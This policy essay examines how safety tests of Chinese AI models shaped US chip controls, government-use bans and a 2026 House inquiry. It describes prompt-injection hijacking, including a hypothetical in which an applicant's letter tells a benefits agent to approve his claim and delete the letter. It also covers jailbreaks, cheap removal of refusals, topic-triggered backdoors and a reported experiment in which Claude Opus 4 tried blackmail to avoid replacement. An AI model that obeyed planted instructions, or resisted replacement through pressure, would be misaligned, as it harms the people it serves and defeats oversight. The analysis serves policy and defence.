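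Clark's written answers to Congress in September 2025 put a refusal count closer to a demand for chip controls than any of the other documents do. Representative Stevens had asked how urgent the threat was from models without safeguards. Clark replied that R1-0528 had refused only 4 of 24 questions about biological weapons, and in the next paragraph urged Congress to keep DeepSeek from the infrastructure it needed "to surpass U.S. AI developers". Losing a technological lead is a different problem from a chatbot that answers too freely, though a reader could easily take the second point as following from the first. Clark had also just written that the R1 models created no materially new national security risks.

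### Models copied from American ones

American developers linked chips and safeguards more directly in 2026. They accused Chinese companies of distilling the American models by collecting their answers on a huge scale, and argued that a model made this way gains the original's abilities but not its safeguards.

*China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) presented the accusations to the House China committee that April. Mahmood directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump. He cited Anthropic's report of more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with the Chinese developer MiniMax responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges. These numbers measure how much copying Anthropic detected, not how the resulting models respond to dangerous requests.

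The claim about safeguards is partly true by definition, because a company that copies Claude's answers doesn't get Anthropic's filters or its staff who look for misuse. However, a model can learn refusals from another model's answers, and the company decides whether to keep those refusals in the training data.

The two available experiments gave mixed results, and neither tested copying from an American model. Zhou and colleagues found that Llama became less safe after DeepSeek trained it on R1's outputs. But when Murphy and colleagues tested a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained the same way, it refused nearly every plain request until they retrained it. A proper test would compare two copies of the same Chinese model, one trained on Claude's answers and one not. Without such a test, the claim is a reasonable guess about what a hurried copier would do.

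Distillation also complicates the case for chip controls. According to Mahmood, Chinese companies copy American models because they are short of money, talent and chips. If so, tighter controls would give them more reason to copy, unless American companies also got better at stopping them. Large-scale copying still takes chips to train and run the new model, so the controls would remain an obstacle, though a less reliable one.

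### The argument step by step

None of these people sets out in full how a safety test is supposed to support a chip control. A listener who hears about R1's answers on bioweapons and then about the H20 has to supply something like this:

1. Chinese models answer dangerous questions.
2. Stronger Chinese models will give real help to people who ask them.
3. With fewer chips, Chinese developers will take longer to build stronger models.
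4. So chip controls reduce the danger.

#### Willingness to answer

The first step is roughly true of DeepSeek but less true of Chinese models in general. For instance, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, and several American models from 2025 refused only about a tenth of SecureBio's risky biology prompts.

More importantly, the argument barely depends on this step. Anyone can remove the refusals from an open-weight model for a few hundred or a few thousand dollars, so a very capable one would be dangerous even if it had passed every refusal test at release. Amodei made the corresponding point about less capable models when discussing the release of weights on ChinaTalk: "If a model is not that powerful, then it's not concerning either way."

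Access to chips doesn't much affect a model's willingness to comply either. Teaching a model to refuse takes far less computing power than training it, so developers can choose whether to do it whether they have few chips or many.

#### Real help

The argument therefore depends mostly on the second step, which requires capability tests rather than refusal tests. In 2025 the capability evidence was thin. Clark had told the House committee in June that both versions of R1 were about six months behind the American frontier on some of Anthropic's national-security tests. One test measured how much a model could speed up the training of another AI model. The original R1 achieved a median improvement of 0.4 per cent and R1-0528 achieved 8.5 per cent, compared with 200 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and 400 per cent for an experienced engineer.

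R1-0528 did better at hacking. Clark reported that it solved three of the ten challenges every time, and about 40 per cent of the time solved a difficult one that the original R1 had always failed. That is a lot of progress from four months and what he called a slight modification of the model. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 have since shown that Chinese open-weight models can carry out serious attacks without human help, so good evidence now supports the second step for hacking. For biology it is still mostly a forecast, since the largest laboratory trial found no clear benefit to novices even from the best American models of mid-2025.

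Clark said that if a Chinese model outscored the leading American ones on Anthropic's private tests, the company would see its capabilities as worth considering for national security. That standard seems too lenient for misuse. An open-weight model as good at biology as Claude Opus 4 would raise the concerns that led Anthropic to add protections to Opus 4, even if it came out a year later and American models had improved by then.

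#### Fewer chips, slower progress

There is decent evidence that chips constrain Chinese developers. Liang has said so, and Clark cited reports that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. Clark also cited Liang on a fourfold disadvantage in computing power, but described it differently in two answers. In one, he said Chinese laboratories need up to four times as much computing power to match American results. In the other, he said DeepSeek operates at a fourfold disadvantage because it can't get enough chips. The need for more computing power in the first answer could come from less efficient methods, which export controls wouldn't explain.

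Suppose that DeepSeek really does have a quarter of an American rival's computing power. Fist and Amodei both estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year. If a developer has 1/R of its rival's computing power, and its supply doesn't grow, it can train a model as good as its rival's current one after

t = ln R / ln 4 years.

A fourfold disadvantage then amounts to a delay of one year, and a tenfold disadvantage to about 20 months. If the developer's computing power also doubles every year, the computing power needed falls eightfold a year relative to what the developer has, and the fourfold disadvantage causes a delay of only eight months. The formula leaves out talent, data and distillation, but it shows why controls can only delay a developer's access to a capability. It also shows that each additional month of delay requires a larger cut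 in chips.

DeepSeek has also got unusually good results from limited hardware. In a January 2026 letter to Lutnick, committee chairman John Moolenaar described company records showing that Nvidia staff had helped DeepSeek train more efficiently on H800s, the chips Nvidia had weakened for China (House Select Committee on the CCP (2026)). He presented this as a reason for stricter controls. It is also evidence that chip counts can understate what a skilled developer will do with the chips.

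Supporters of the controls reply that DeepSeek would have done far better with more chips. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, quoted the view, from a RAND commentary, that Americans should be glad DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,000 H800s and not on 200,000 of Nvidia's latest chips. This argument is persuasive for large training runs, but it doesn't apply to a criminal who downloads the finished weights, because chip controls on China don't stop him from running them on rented machines in Europe or the United States.

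#### Less danger

A delay reduces danger only if somebody uses the time. The UK AI Security Institute estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months in hacking, which software companies could use to fix flaws that the newest closed models find. Governments could use a delay to improve screening of synthetic DNA orders or to prepare for outbreaks. Amodei hoped American developers would use part of it for safety research.

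Theft or an American release could also cut the delay short. The LessWrong post predicted that China and several other countries could steal the first superhuman models almost immediately, though they might lack the chips to run many copies. An American company could also publish the weights of an equally capable model, which would give the same criminals access to it regardless of what China could buy.

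The four steps give some support to chip controls, based on evidence that capable Chinese models are close and that limited access to chips slows their development. R1's refusal rate adds only a hint of how DeepSeek would handle a more dangerous model.

The argument also differs from Amodei's own. He worried mainly about what China's government could do with very powerful AI. How a model answers a member of the public who asks about anthrax doesn't affect that risk, because a government can train refusals out of any model it controls.

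### How far ahead American models are

People who argue for controls have given very different accounts of the American lead:

| Speaker | Date | Stated American lead | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI executive quoted by the House Select Committee on the CCP | April 2025 | About 3 months | The committee wanted more controls |
| Fist | April 2025 | About 8 months | Keep the controls |
| Clark | June 2025 | About 6 months | Strengthen the controls |
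| Lutnick | September 2025 | DeepSeek "far behind" | Don't rely on foreign AI |
| Mahmood | April 2026 | About 7 months | Chinese companies depend on copying |

Almost any US lead seems to support export controls, because a narrow lead can be used to argue that they are urgent and a wide one that they work. Clark made both arguments in his September answers, saying that R1 had cut the lead from 18 months to 6 and that DeepSeek's failure to release another major model showed that the controls were effective. These claims can both be true, because the lead might have shrunk even more without controls. But neither the size of the lead nor a change in it can show that without an estimate of how Chinese developers would have done with unlimited chips.

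Lutnick's use of the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation has a related problem. He cited the same report as proof that American AI dominates and that Chinese AI is dangerous. These claims are compatible if the danger is to the user, since a weak model can be easy to hijack, but they conflict if the danger is supposed to justify chip controls. That danger would have to come from the model's capabilities, and DeepSeek trailed on the capability tests. Anyone using the evaluation to support chip controls would need to cite those results and explain why a model that failed 60 per cent of the Cybench challenges was already a concern. They would have to argue that its successors would fail fewer, which turned out to be right.

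### Objections to the controls

Nvidia's argument, as ChinaTalk's host put it to Amodei, is that every chip it can't sell in China creates a customer for Huawei. Nvidia has an obvious interest in selling there. According to Clark, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered $16 billion worth of its H20 chips in the first quarter of 2025 alone. But the argument doesn't depend on Nvidia's motives, and Amodei conceded most of it for the long run. He thought China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but that this hardly mattered because the critical period would come between 2026 and 2030. *DeepSeek*, Allen's testimony to the same House Science subcommittee, already warned about Huawei's gains.

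So the disagreement is largely about when very powerful AI will arrive. If it arrives soon, a few years of inferior Chinese chips could be decisive. If it takes until the late 2030s, the United States will have helped create a rival chip industry and lost the leverage that Fist described. AI progress in 2026 has favoured Amodei's side of this argument, though Chinese developers have stayed within a few months of the frontier in several fields despite the controls.

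Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the controls may be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. Scarcity probably did encourage some of DeepSeek's inventions. But American developers can also adopt published methods, and they have more chips to use them on, so an efficiency gain doesn't necessarily shrink the gap. Stoyanovich also doubted that pressure would work. According to NYU, she told the subcommittee that a "Cold War" over AI benefits nobody, because people find ways to do things "differently, cheaper, and better".

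Chip scarcity might also make Chinese models less safe, though the evidence for this is weak. A company with too few chips and a much richer competitor has a reason to put all its resources into capability and leave safety for later. If that happens, chip controls would worsen the first step of the argument while delaying the second. But DeepSeek's lightweight alignment saved mostly on human reviewers, according to Stoyanovich, and it's hard to blame export controls for that. Zhipu worked under the same controls and released a model that resisted public jailbreaks fairly well. Competition seems a more likely cause of neglect, and it affects American companies too.

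Other critics worry about openness. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that IBM and Meta founded, asked the White House in 2025 to avoid export controls on open models. Those controls are a different policy from chip controls, but Anthropic asked in its submission for both chip controls and restrictions on exporting "certain model weights." Open weights help outside researchers study safety. FAR.AI could retrain a DeepSeek model in its own laboratory, and CAISI could run GLM-5.2 on its own servers, because the developers had published the weights. If new rules made Chinese companies more secretive, American evaluators would know less about those companies' models.

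#### Working with Chinese developers

Persuading Chinese developers would be a more direct way to get better safeguards in their models. Amodei favoured trying, and said he'd be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods. But he understood that American officials had found little interest when they raised AI safety with China, and he thought only very strong evidence of a shared danger would change that (ChinaTalk). He thought treaties might make things 10 per cent safer, and that this was worth having.

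Joint testing could start without a treaty. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to work on safeguards, and Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service before releasing the weights. Outside evaluators could use such intervals to report weaknesses while the developer can still fix them. American officials would have to accept that good advice about safeguards improves a competitor's product. Chinese developers would have to trust a laboratory inside the Commerce Department, which also restricts their access to chips.

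Clark was more pessimistic. He told Congress that the United States could manage dangerous AI behaviour at home but "can't manage it in China". He cited an experiment in which Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced, and said that models from every major laboratory behaved similarly. That could equally be a reason to share research on the problem.

Beijing's complaint of "economic coercion" addresses the export controls but not the safety tests. The most informative Chinese response to the tests came from DeepSeek, whose own testing confirmed that the unfiltered R1 was easy to jailbreak.

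### Reasons behind later chip decisions

Chip controls mostly loosened after the worst safety test results, which suggests that the tests did not drive chip policy. In July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed much of it but called strict export controls a crucial next step. The next month BIS approved sales of the H20, a chip Anthropic had spent half a year asking it to block.

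Ten weeks after CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek and Lutnick's warning about foreign AI, President Trump announced that he would allow sales to China of the H200, a much better chip. The conditions cover issues such as military use and supply for American buyers. They require a laboratory to test the chips but don't require any testing of the models that Chinese companies train on them.

Moolenaar, a critic of that decision, used test results in his letter of 28 January. He wanted Commerce to enforce the ban on military use so strictly that H200 sales might stop altogether. As evidence, he cited Chinese military organisations' adoption of DeepSeek's models, even though DeepSeek had looked like an ordinary civilian company when Nvidia helped it (House Select Committee on the CCP). He argued that no exporter could reliably promise that a Chinese customer's chips would never serve the military.

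The letter also describes a safety test by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that R1 was up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects the Party considers sensitive, such as the Uyghurs. CrowdStrike couldn't determine why. Moolenaar didn't give the starting rate, so the increase could be from 2 to 3 per cent or from 20 to 30. He used this result to ask for limits on Chinese models in American industry, and the evidence of military adoption to ask for limits on chips. This division is sensible because insecure code harms whoever uses the model.

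BIS tightened the rules in November 2026 by limiting remote access, as the House committee had recommended 19 months earlier. BIS said it was concerned about foreign military and intelligence use, and a refusal test has little bearing on that.

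## From test results to bans on government use

On 24 January 2025, four days after R1's release, the US Navy told its members to avoid DeepSeek. NASA blocked it a week later. By March, Virginia, Texas and New York had barred it from state devices, according to *LaHood, Gottheimer Urge U.S. Governors to Ban DeepSeek from Government Devices*, from Darin LaHood's office. CAISI's evaluation came about six months later.

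### Two bills in Congress

On 6 February 2025, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, announced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. It would stop federal employees from using DeepSeek on government-issued devices, much as an existing policy does for TikTok (Brown, 2025, *House lawmakers propose DeepSeek ban on U.S. government devices*, Associated Press).

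The sponsors' case was almost entirely about where users' data could go. In *Gottheimer, LaHood Introduce New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Americans from DeepSeek* (2025), from Josh Gottheimer's office, they said DeepSeek's code could share user data with China Mobile, a state-owned company that American regulators had already banned. LaHood said DeepSeek stored Americans' information "for unidentified use by the CCP". Neither man mentioned jailbreaks or hijacking, although Cisco had published its test six days earlier. Gottheimer also accused the CCP of spreading disinformation, but he cited no test of DeepSeek's answers.

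Lawmakers' claims about data became more cautious from February to April. In February, Gottheimer said there was evidence that the Chinese Communist Party was using DeepSeek to steal sensitive data. In their March letter to governors, he and LaHood wrote that the Party "could use" it to do so. In April, the House select committee on the Party acknowledged in *DeepSeek Unmasked* that the extent of data transmission "remains unconfirmed", as CyberScoop reported. Even without proof of theft, a government can reasonably ban DeepSeek from official phones to keep its employees' questions out of China, where the company's privacy policy said it stored user data.

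The select committee also recommended that federal agencies stop buying or using Chinese AI models. In June 2025 its chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, introduced the No Adversarial AI Act to do this. MeriTalk reported that, under the bill, agencies could use AI from companies like DeepSeek only with approval from Congress and the White House budget office. According to The Tribune's *US lawmakers unveil Bipartisan 'No Adversarial AI Act' to block Chinese-Controlled AI*, a federal procurement council would keep a list of the banned products.

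Moolenaar gave a broad reason: "The CCP doesn't innovate – it steals, scales, and subverts." Supporters also cited DeepSeek's ties to the Party and its storage of data in China. But this bill would cover far more than a phone app, and the data argument is much weaker for a model that an agency runs on its own servers.

Neither bill appears to have become law. U.S. Congress' *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025) records that the first went to the House Oversight Committee, and wtfvote.us' *No Adversarial AI Act* listed the second as still there in mid-2026. In November 2026, Moolenaar again recommended a ban across the federal government. If Congress doesn't pass the bills before its term ends in early January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

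CAISI's evaluation came too late to inspire either bill. LaHood had already been promoting the device ban for almost eight months when he said in September 2025 that he hoped the evaluation would win support for it.

### The bans in the defence act

Congress did pass two narrower bans in the fiscal year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. President Trump signed it on 18 December 2025, according to the America First Policy Institute (AFPI).

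The first ban gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to require the removal of any AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent company, High Flyer, from the Pentagon's systems and devices. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the text in *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*. Contractors may not use such AI on Pentagon contracts, though the section doesn't stop them from using it in other work. The secretary can grant waivers for research, security testing, military operations and "mission critical functions".

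This ban is narrower than some summaries suggest. The law firm WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) says that the Pentagon may not use AI systems from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. But the law requires the secretary only to *consider* excluding AI from other companies in those countries, if he decides that it poses a risk to national security. A defence contractor may still use a model from Alibaba or Moonshot unless the secretary has excluded it.

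The second ban covers intelligence agencies, and its text is in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*. It gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to draw up rules for removing "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" from national security systems. Section 1532 covers any AI that DeepSeek developed, including the weights, but Section 6604 seems to leave out weights that an agency downloads and runs itself.

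| Measure | Date | What it covers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, Texas and New York bans | Early 2025 | DeepSeek on state devices | Adopted |
| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act | February 2025 | DeepSeek on federal devices | Proposed |
| No Adversarial AI Act | June 2025 | Listed AI from adversary countries, in all federal agencies | Proposed |
| Defence act, section 1532 | December 2025 | All DeepSeek and High Flyer AI, at the Pentagon and in its contracts | Law |
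| Defence act, section 6604 | December 2025 | DeepSeek's app or service, on intelligence systems | Law |
| House chairmen's proposal | November 2026 | Chinese models in federal systems, contract work and sensitive infrastructure | Recommended |

Lawyers have compared section 1532 with the 2019 defence act, which banned equipment from Huawei. Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security* treats both as part of a decade in which Congress increasingly used defence acts to remove particular companies' products from the defence supply chain. Neither sets a test that a named company could pass to get off the list, and section 1532 also bans "successor" AI, so the ban would still apply if DeepSeek fixed every weakness CAISI found.

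The next defence act could widen the bans. By mid-October 2026, the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

### Which findings support which bans

The case for a ban depends on whom the weakness would hurt and whether the ban covers the app, the weights or both.

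| Finding | Who is most at risk | Case for banning the app | Case for banning the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data goes to China | The agency and people in its records | Strong | Weak if they run on American servers |
| Outsiders can hijack the model as an agent | The agency | Strong if the app can act on messages or files | Strong for models that do badly in tests |
| Jailbreaks work | Mostly third parties | Weak | Weak, except for public chatbots |
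| Answers favour the Chinese Communist Party | People who rely on the agency's work | Moderate | Moderate, mainly for work on China |
| The model is good at hacking | Third parties | None | None |

The best reason to ban DeepSeek's app is that it sends user data to DeepSeek. A ban on the app does not settle whether an agency should run the model's weights in a government data centre, where no prompts go to DeepSeek.

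Hijacking is the best reason to ban the weights too. Suppose a benefits office has an AI agent that reads applicants' letters and updates their files. One applicant hides a line in his letter telling the agent to approve the claim and delete the letter. If the agent obeys, the office loses money and evidence, even if the model runs on a server in Virginia. CAISI found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 was 12 times as likely as American models to follow planted instructions, so an office with such an agent has good reason to avoid that model.

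That evidence supports a ban on DeepSeek's models much better than a ban on all Chinese models. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 withstood every public hijacking attack that CAISI tried in July 2026, though it did worse than closed American models against tailored attacks.

Jailbreak results are much less relevant to an agency's own use of a model. A civil servant who wanted instructions for a weapon could download an open-weight model at home, so banning it in his office would hardly protect the potential victims, who would mostly be people outside the agency. Jailbreaks are a risk for an agency that offers a chatbot to the public, because a visitor could make it give false or abusive answers under the agency's name. Any American model that is easy to jailbreak would pose the same risk.

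Political bias matters most where staff rely on a model for work on China. V3.1 repeated Chinese Communist Party claims more than twice as often in Chinese as in English, which could mislead an intelligence analyst who uses it to summarise Chinese documents. But section 6604, the ban written for intelligence agencies, does not seem to cover this use if the agency runs the weights itself.

A model's skill at hacking is no reason to ban it from government computers, because the same skill might help the staff who defend them. A Pentagon ban also wouldn't stop criminals from using the same weights.

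### The House chairmen's inquiry

The chairmen of two House committees wanted restrictions on Chinese models to extend beyond government offices. On 29 April 2026, Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the Homeland Security Committee, opened a joint inquiry into American companies' use of these models. They wrote first to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen said in the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) that the two companies' choices "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day". Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that they cited concerns including data security, censorship and distillation. They added DoorDash to the inquiry in July.

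Over seven months, the committees collected documents and internal evaluation records, held private roundtables and received classified briefings. They published their 50-page report on 20 November. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which is based on roughly the first 20 pages, found no allegation that any of the three companies had broken the law. The committees called the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive" examples.

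#### What the three companies were doing

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. The committees accepted that user data is much less likely to go directly to China when a company hosts the model on American servers, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). That weakens one of the main concerns behind the inquiry, at least for Airbnb.

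Hijacking could still be a problem, because guests and hosts write the messages the assistant reads, and a dishonest one could plant instructions in them. The potential harm depends on what the assistant can do. A successful attack might only produce a silly answer if the assistant just suggests replies, but it could be expensive if the assistant can issue refunds or change bookings. Airbnb would need to test its customised model to assess the risk, because a published score for Qwen would not reflect Airbnb's changes.

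DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had deployed 25 Chinese model families with computing and running costs of at least $5,000 each. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

This makes the chairmen's comparison with Huawei look strained. They recalled that Congress had to set up a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" Huawei and ZTE equipment, and warned of the same outcome for AI. Software is much easier to replace than a transmitter on a rural tower, and DoorDash's answer suggests that it could replace Chinese models in most of its uses. The chairmen have a better argument about tracing the models, because a business may not know whose weights are inside a product, while a telephone company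 knows who made its transmitters.

Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in Cursor, on a base model from Moonshot, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified it. Hijacking is a real danger for a coding agent because it reads unfamiliar files and runs commands. Section 1532 would not stop a defence contractor from using Composer 2 unless the Pentagon had extended the ban to Moonshot.

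#### Behaviour that ordinary tests may miss

The House Homeland Security Committee's fifth finding is that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". As evidence, the chairmen cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. CrowdStrike had reported this behaviour in R1. A standard coding test would probably miss it because coding prompts rarely mention subjects such as the Uyghurs.

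A better test could detect whether a model writes different code when a prompt mentions the Uyghurs. The tester would give the model the same programming task with and without the mention and compare the code. This works only if the tester thinks of the right subject. A planted backdoor could respond to a phrase that nobody would guess, so passing even a thorough test can't prove that a model has no backdoor.

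This is true of American models as well. To justify a rule for Chinese models alone, the chairmen need a reason to distrust Chinese developers that doesn't depend on test scores. They write that the developers increasingly "answer to Beijing", and China's 2017 intelligence law does require organisations to assist the state's intelligence work. A government can sensibly refuse a supplier that a rival state could compel to commit sabotage, even if no one has found any. But if that is the reason for the rule, it would apply even to a Chinese model that resisted hijacking well in tests, and a poor result would add little to the case for banning all Chinese models.

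The chairmen cited test results from NIST and Anthropic, which they called only "an American frontier AI developer", to show how good Zhipu's newest model is at hacking. Bot Mutiny reports that someone could also cut the model's refusal rate from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent for an estimated $4,400. These findings are good reasons for banks and utilities to strengthen their defences against attackers who use the model, but they don't show that the model is risky for its users.

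The committees found a July tender in Chinese military procurement records that required DeepSeek for a cyber training centre. A second military project was to use four Chinese companies' models on a network isolated from the internet, according to IANS. The two projects show that China's armed forces find the models useful. An American agency worried about data leaving its network could isolate the models in the same way.

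#### The proposed limits

The chairmen made 12 recommendations. They proposed barring Chinese models from federal agencies and the work of federal contractors, apart from a few waivers, and from the riskiest parts of critical infrastructure. They also called for an American programme of open-weight models, a standard for recording where models come from, systematic evaluation of Chinese models and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product.

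The bill of materials responds more directly to what happened with Composer 2 than the other ideas do. An agency can't apply any rule about models without knowing which ones it is using, and a supplier may not know either unless companies further up the supply chain disclose them.

The tests support the infrastructure limit more strongly than the federal ban, provided the limit covers agents that can take consequential actions. A hijacked agent that can open valves at a water plant could hurt people who never chose the model. But the same danger would justify barring a poorly tested American agent from controlling the valves. Neither the hijacking results nor the data argument gives much reason to ban a model that only drafts a utility's newsletter.

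### The September 2026 security advisory

Much of the chairmen's case about how Chinese companies built their models rests on an advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published on 8 September 2026. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying American models by collecting their answers on an industrial scale, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They said companies hid behind resellers and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. They also argued that DeepSeek's often quoted training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the value of the data the company had taken.

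The agencies' main advice was for American AI companies to watch for suspicious accounts, share intelligence with one another and "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers. This advice doesn't address how safe the copied models are for a government agency to use, and a company could copy a model dishonestly and still produce a secure one.

The agencies accuse DeepSeek of using several American models, including GPT-5, to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so that model can't have supplied data for the original R1, which came out that January. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so.

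A government might punish theft by refusing to use copied models. This would cost the developers little when users pay them nothing. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid no Chinese developer, because they run free model weights on their own or other companies' servers.

### Risk assessments within 72 hours

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has proposed much faster testing. In its June report *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) complained that the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months after finishing it. By then American companies might already be using the models.

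Remler wants Commerce to publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of each major release from seven Chinese developers. Each assessment would include at least the hijacking, jailbreak and censorship tests that CAISI used in 2025. Government staff and some allies would receive any classified results within 96 hours. He asks Congress for $10 million to $20 million a year to pay for this.

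The three-day schedule would be difficult to meet. CAISI took 31 days to publish its assessment of GLM-5.2, which used hijacking attacks tailored to each model. CAISI and the British institute needed a week for Kimi K3, and they tested only hacking. A three-day assessment would probably have to rely on public attacks, and GLM-5.2 looked perfect against those. CAISI could publish quick results first and update them later, as long as it clearly labelled the first version as preliminary.

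Faster testing would also help prevent old results from being used in place of new ones. Remler himself writes that agents based on DeepSeek "are 12 times more likely" to follow malicious instructions, but that figure came from a model released more than a year earlier. DeepSeek had since released V4, which CAISI had not yet tested for hijacking.

In his report, he favours tighter export controls and treats these assessments as a way to target those controls better. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic foundation, funded the work, and CNAS says it keeps full editorial control. He also wants Commerce to write testing guidelines for American companies that host Chinese models, a proposal that is useful even to people who disagree with him about China. The guidelines would cover jailbreaks, planted instructions, bias and backdoors, and he wants hosts to publish their results before offering a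 model. Buyers could then see how the model behaves with the host's protections, which CAISI's tests of bare weights can't show.

### Replies from companies and China

*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that none of the three companies immediately answered a request for comment on the House report. All three had given the committees documents and briefings. *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) describes a letter in which the committee chairmen recognised that companies might choose Chinese models for their capability, lower cost and ease of customisation.

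They also concluded that the United States had no open-weight alternative that could compete on price and performance. In the ranking they consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. A ban would therefore leave contractors with a weaker open model, or with a closed one that costs more and can't be run on their own machines. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, thinks companies will ignore security whenever the insecure product is cheaper. He may be right about some of them, and that is a reason to require testing. Congress has also considered a milder approach. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

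Eric Hartford, who develops uncensored models, objected that officials confuse DeepSeek's app with a copy of the model running on someone's own computer. A ban limited to the app would address that objection, but it would not protect an agency that runs the model itself from hijacking.

Chinese responses have focused on American motives. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the House committee's 2025 claims about DeepSeek "groundless". In *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), published by the state-run newspaper Global Times, Chinese industry experts called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Global Times has an interest in the spread of Chinese models, but the chairmen's own findings on price support the warning about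 costs.

A Chinese magazine translated parts of Remler's report, and Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) republished them with an introduction. The introduction says that the report isn't objective fact and that its talk of threats is meant to lobby for suppressing China. It also says that the United States has used other countries' dependence on American software as a weapon, citing restrictions on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. Another government could use the chairmen's reasoning about dependence to justify banning American models.

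### One security standard for every country

The government could set one standard for all AI models instead of banning them by country of origin. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, distinguishes four dangers from Chinese AI: supply-chain tampering, intelligence collection, help for malicious actors and economic displacement. It argues that each needs its own remedy and warns against copying China's protectionism. It attributes the difficulty of checking AI software for tampering to the technology rather than to China.

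One standard would work well for hijacking. An agency could require every model it uses as an agent to face the same number of tailored attacks, with the tools and protections it will have in use, and reject any that fail too often. GLM-5.2 might pass for some jobs, but DeepSeek's 2025 models would almost certainly fail, and some American models might too. Developers would also have a reason to improve. They don't have one under section 1532, because DeepSeek's scores make no difference there.

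A common rule could also cover data by requiring every supplier to keep government prompts on approved servers. DeepSeek's app would fail that requirement, but its model weights could pass if they ran on an American server. Tests for political bias would need to include questions about other countries as well as China.

The standard would work less well against deliberate sabotage, because a test can't rule out a well-hidden backdoor. For weapons systems or intelligence work, an agency might reasonably reject every model from a developer that a rival government can compel, and use the common tests to choose among the rest. That extra caution would be harder to justify for a public library's website. In either case, suppliers would have to disclose which models their products use.
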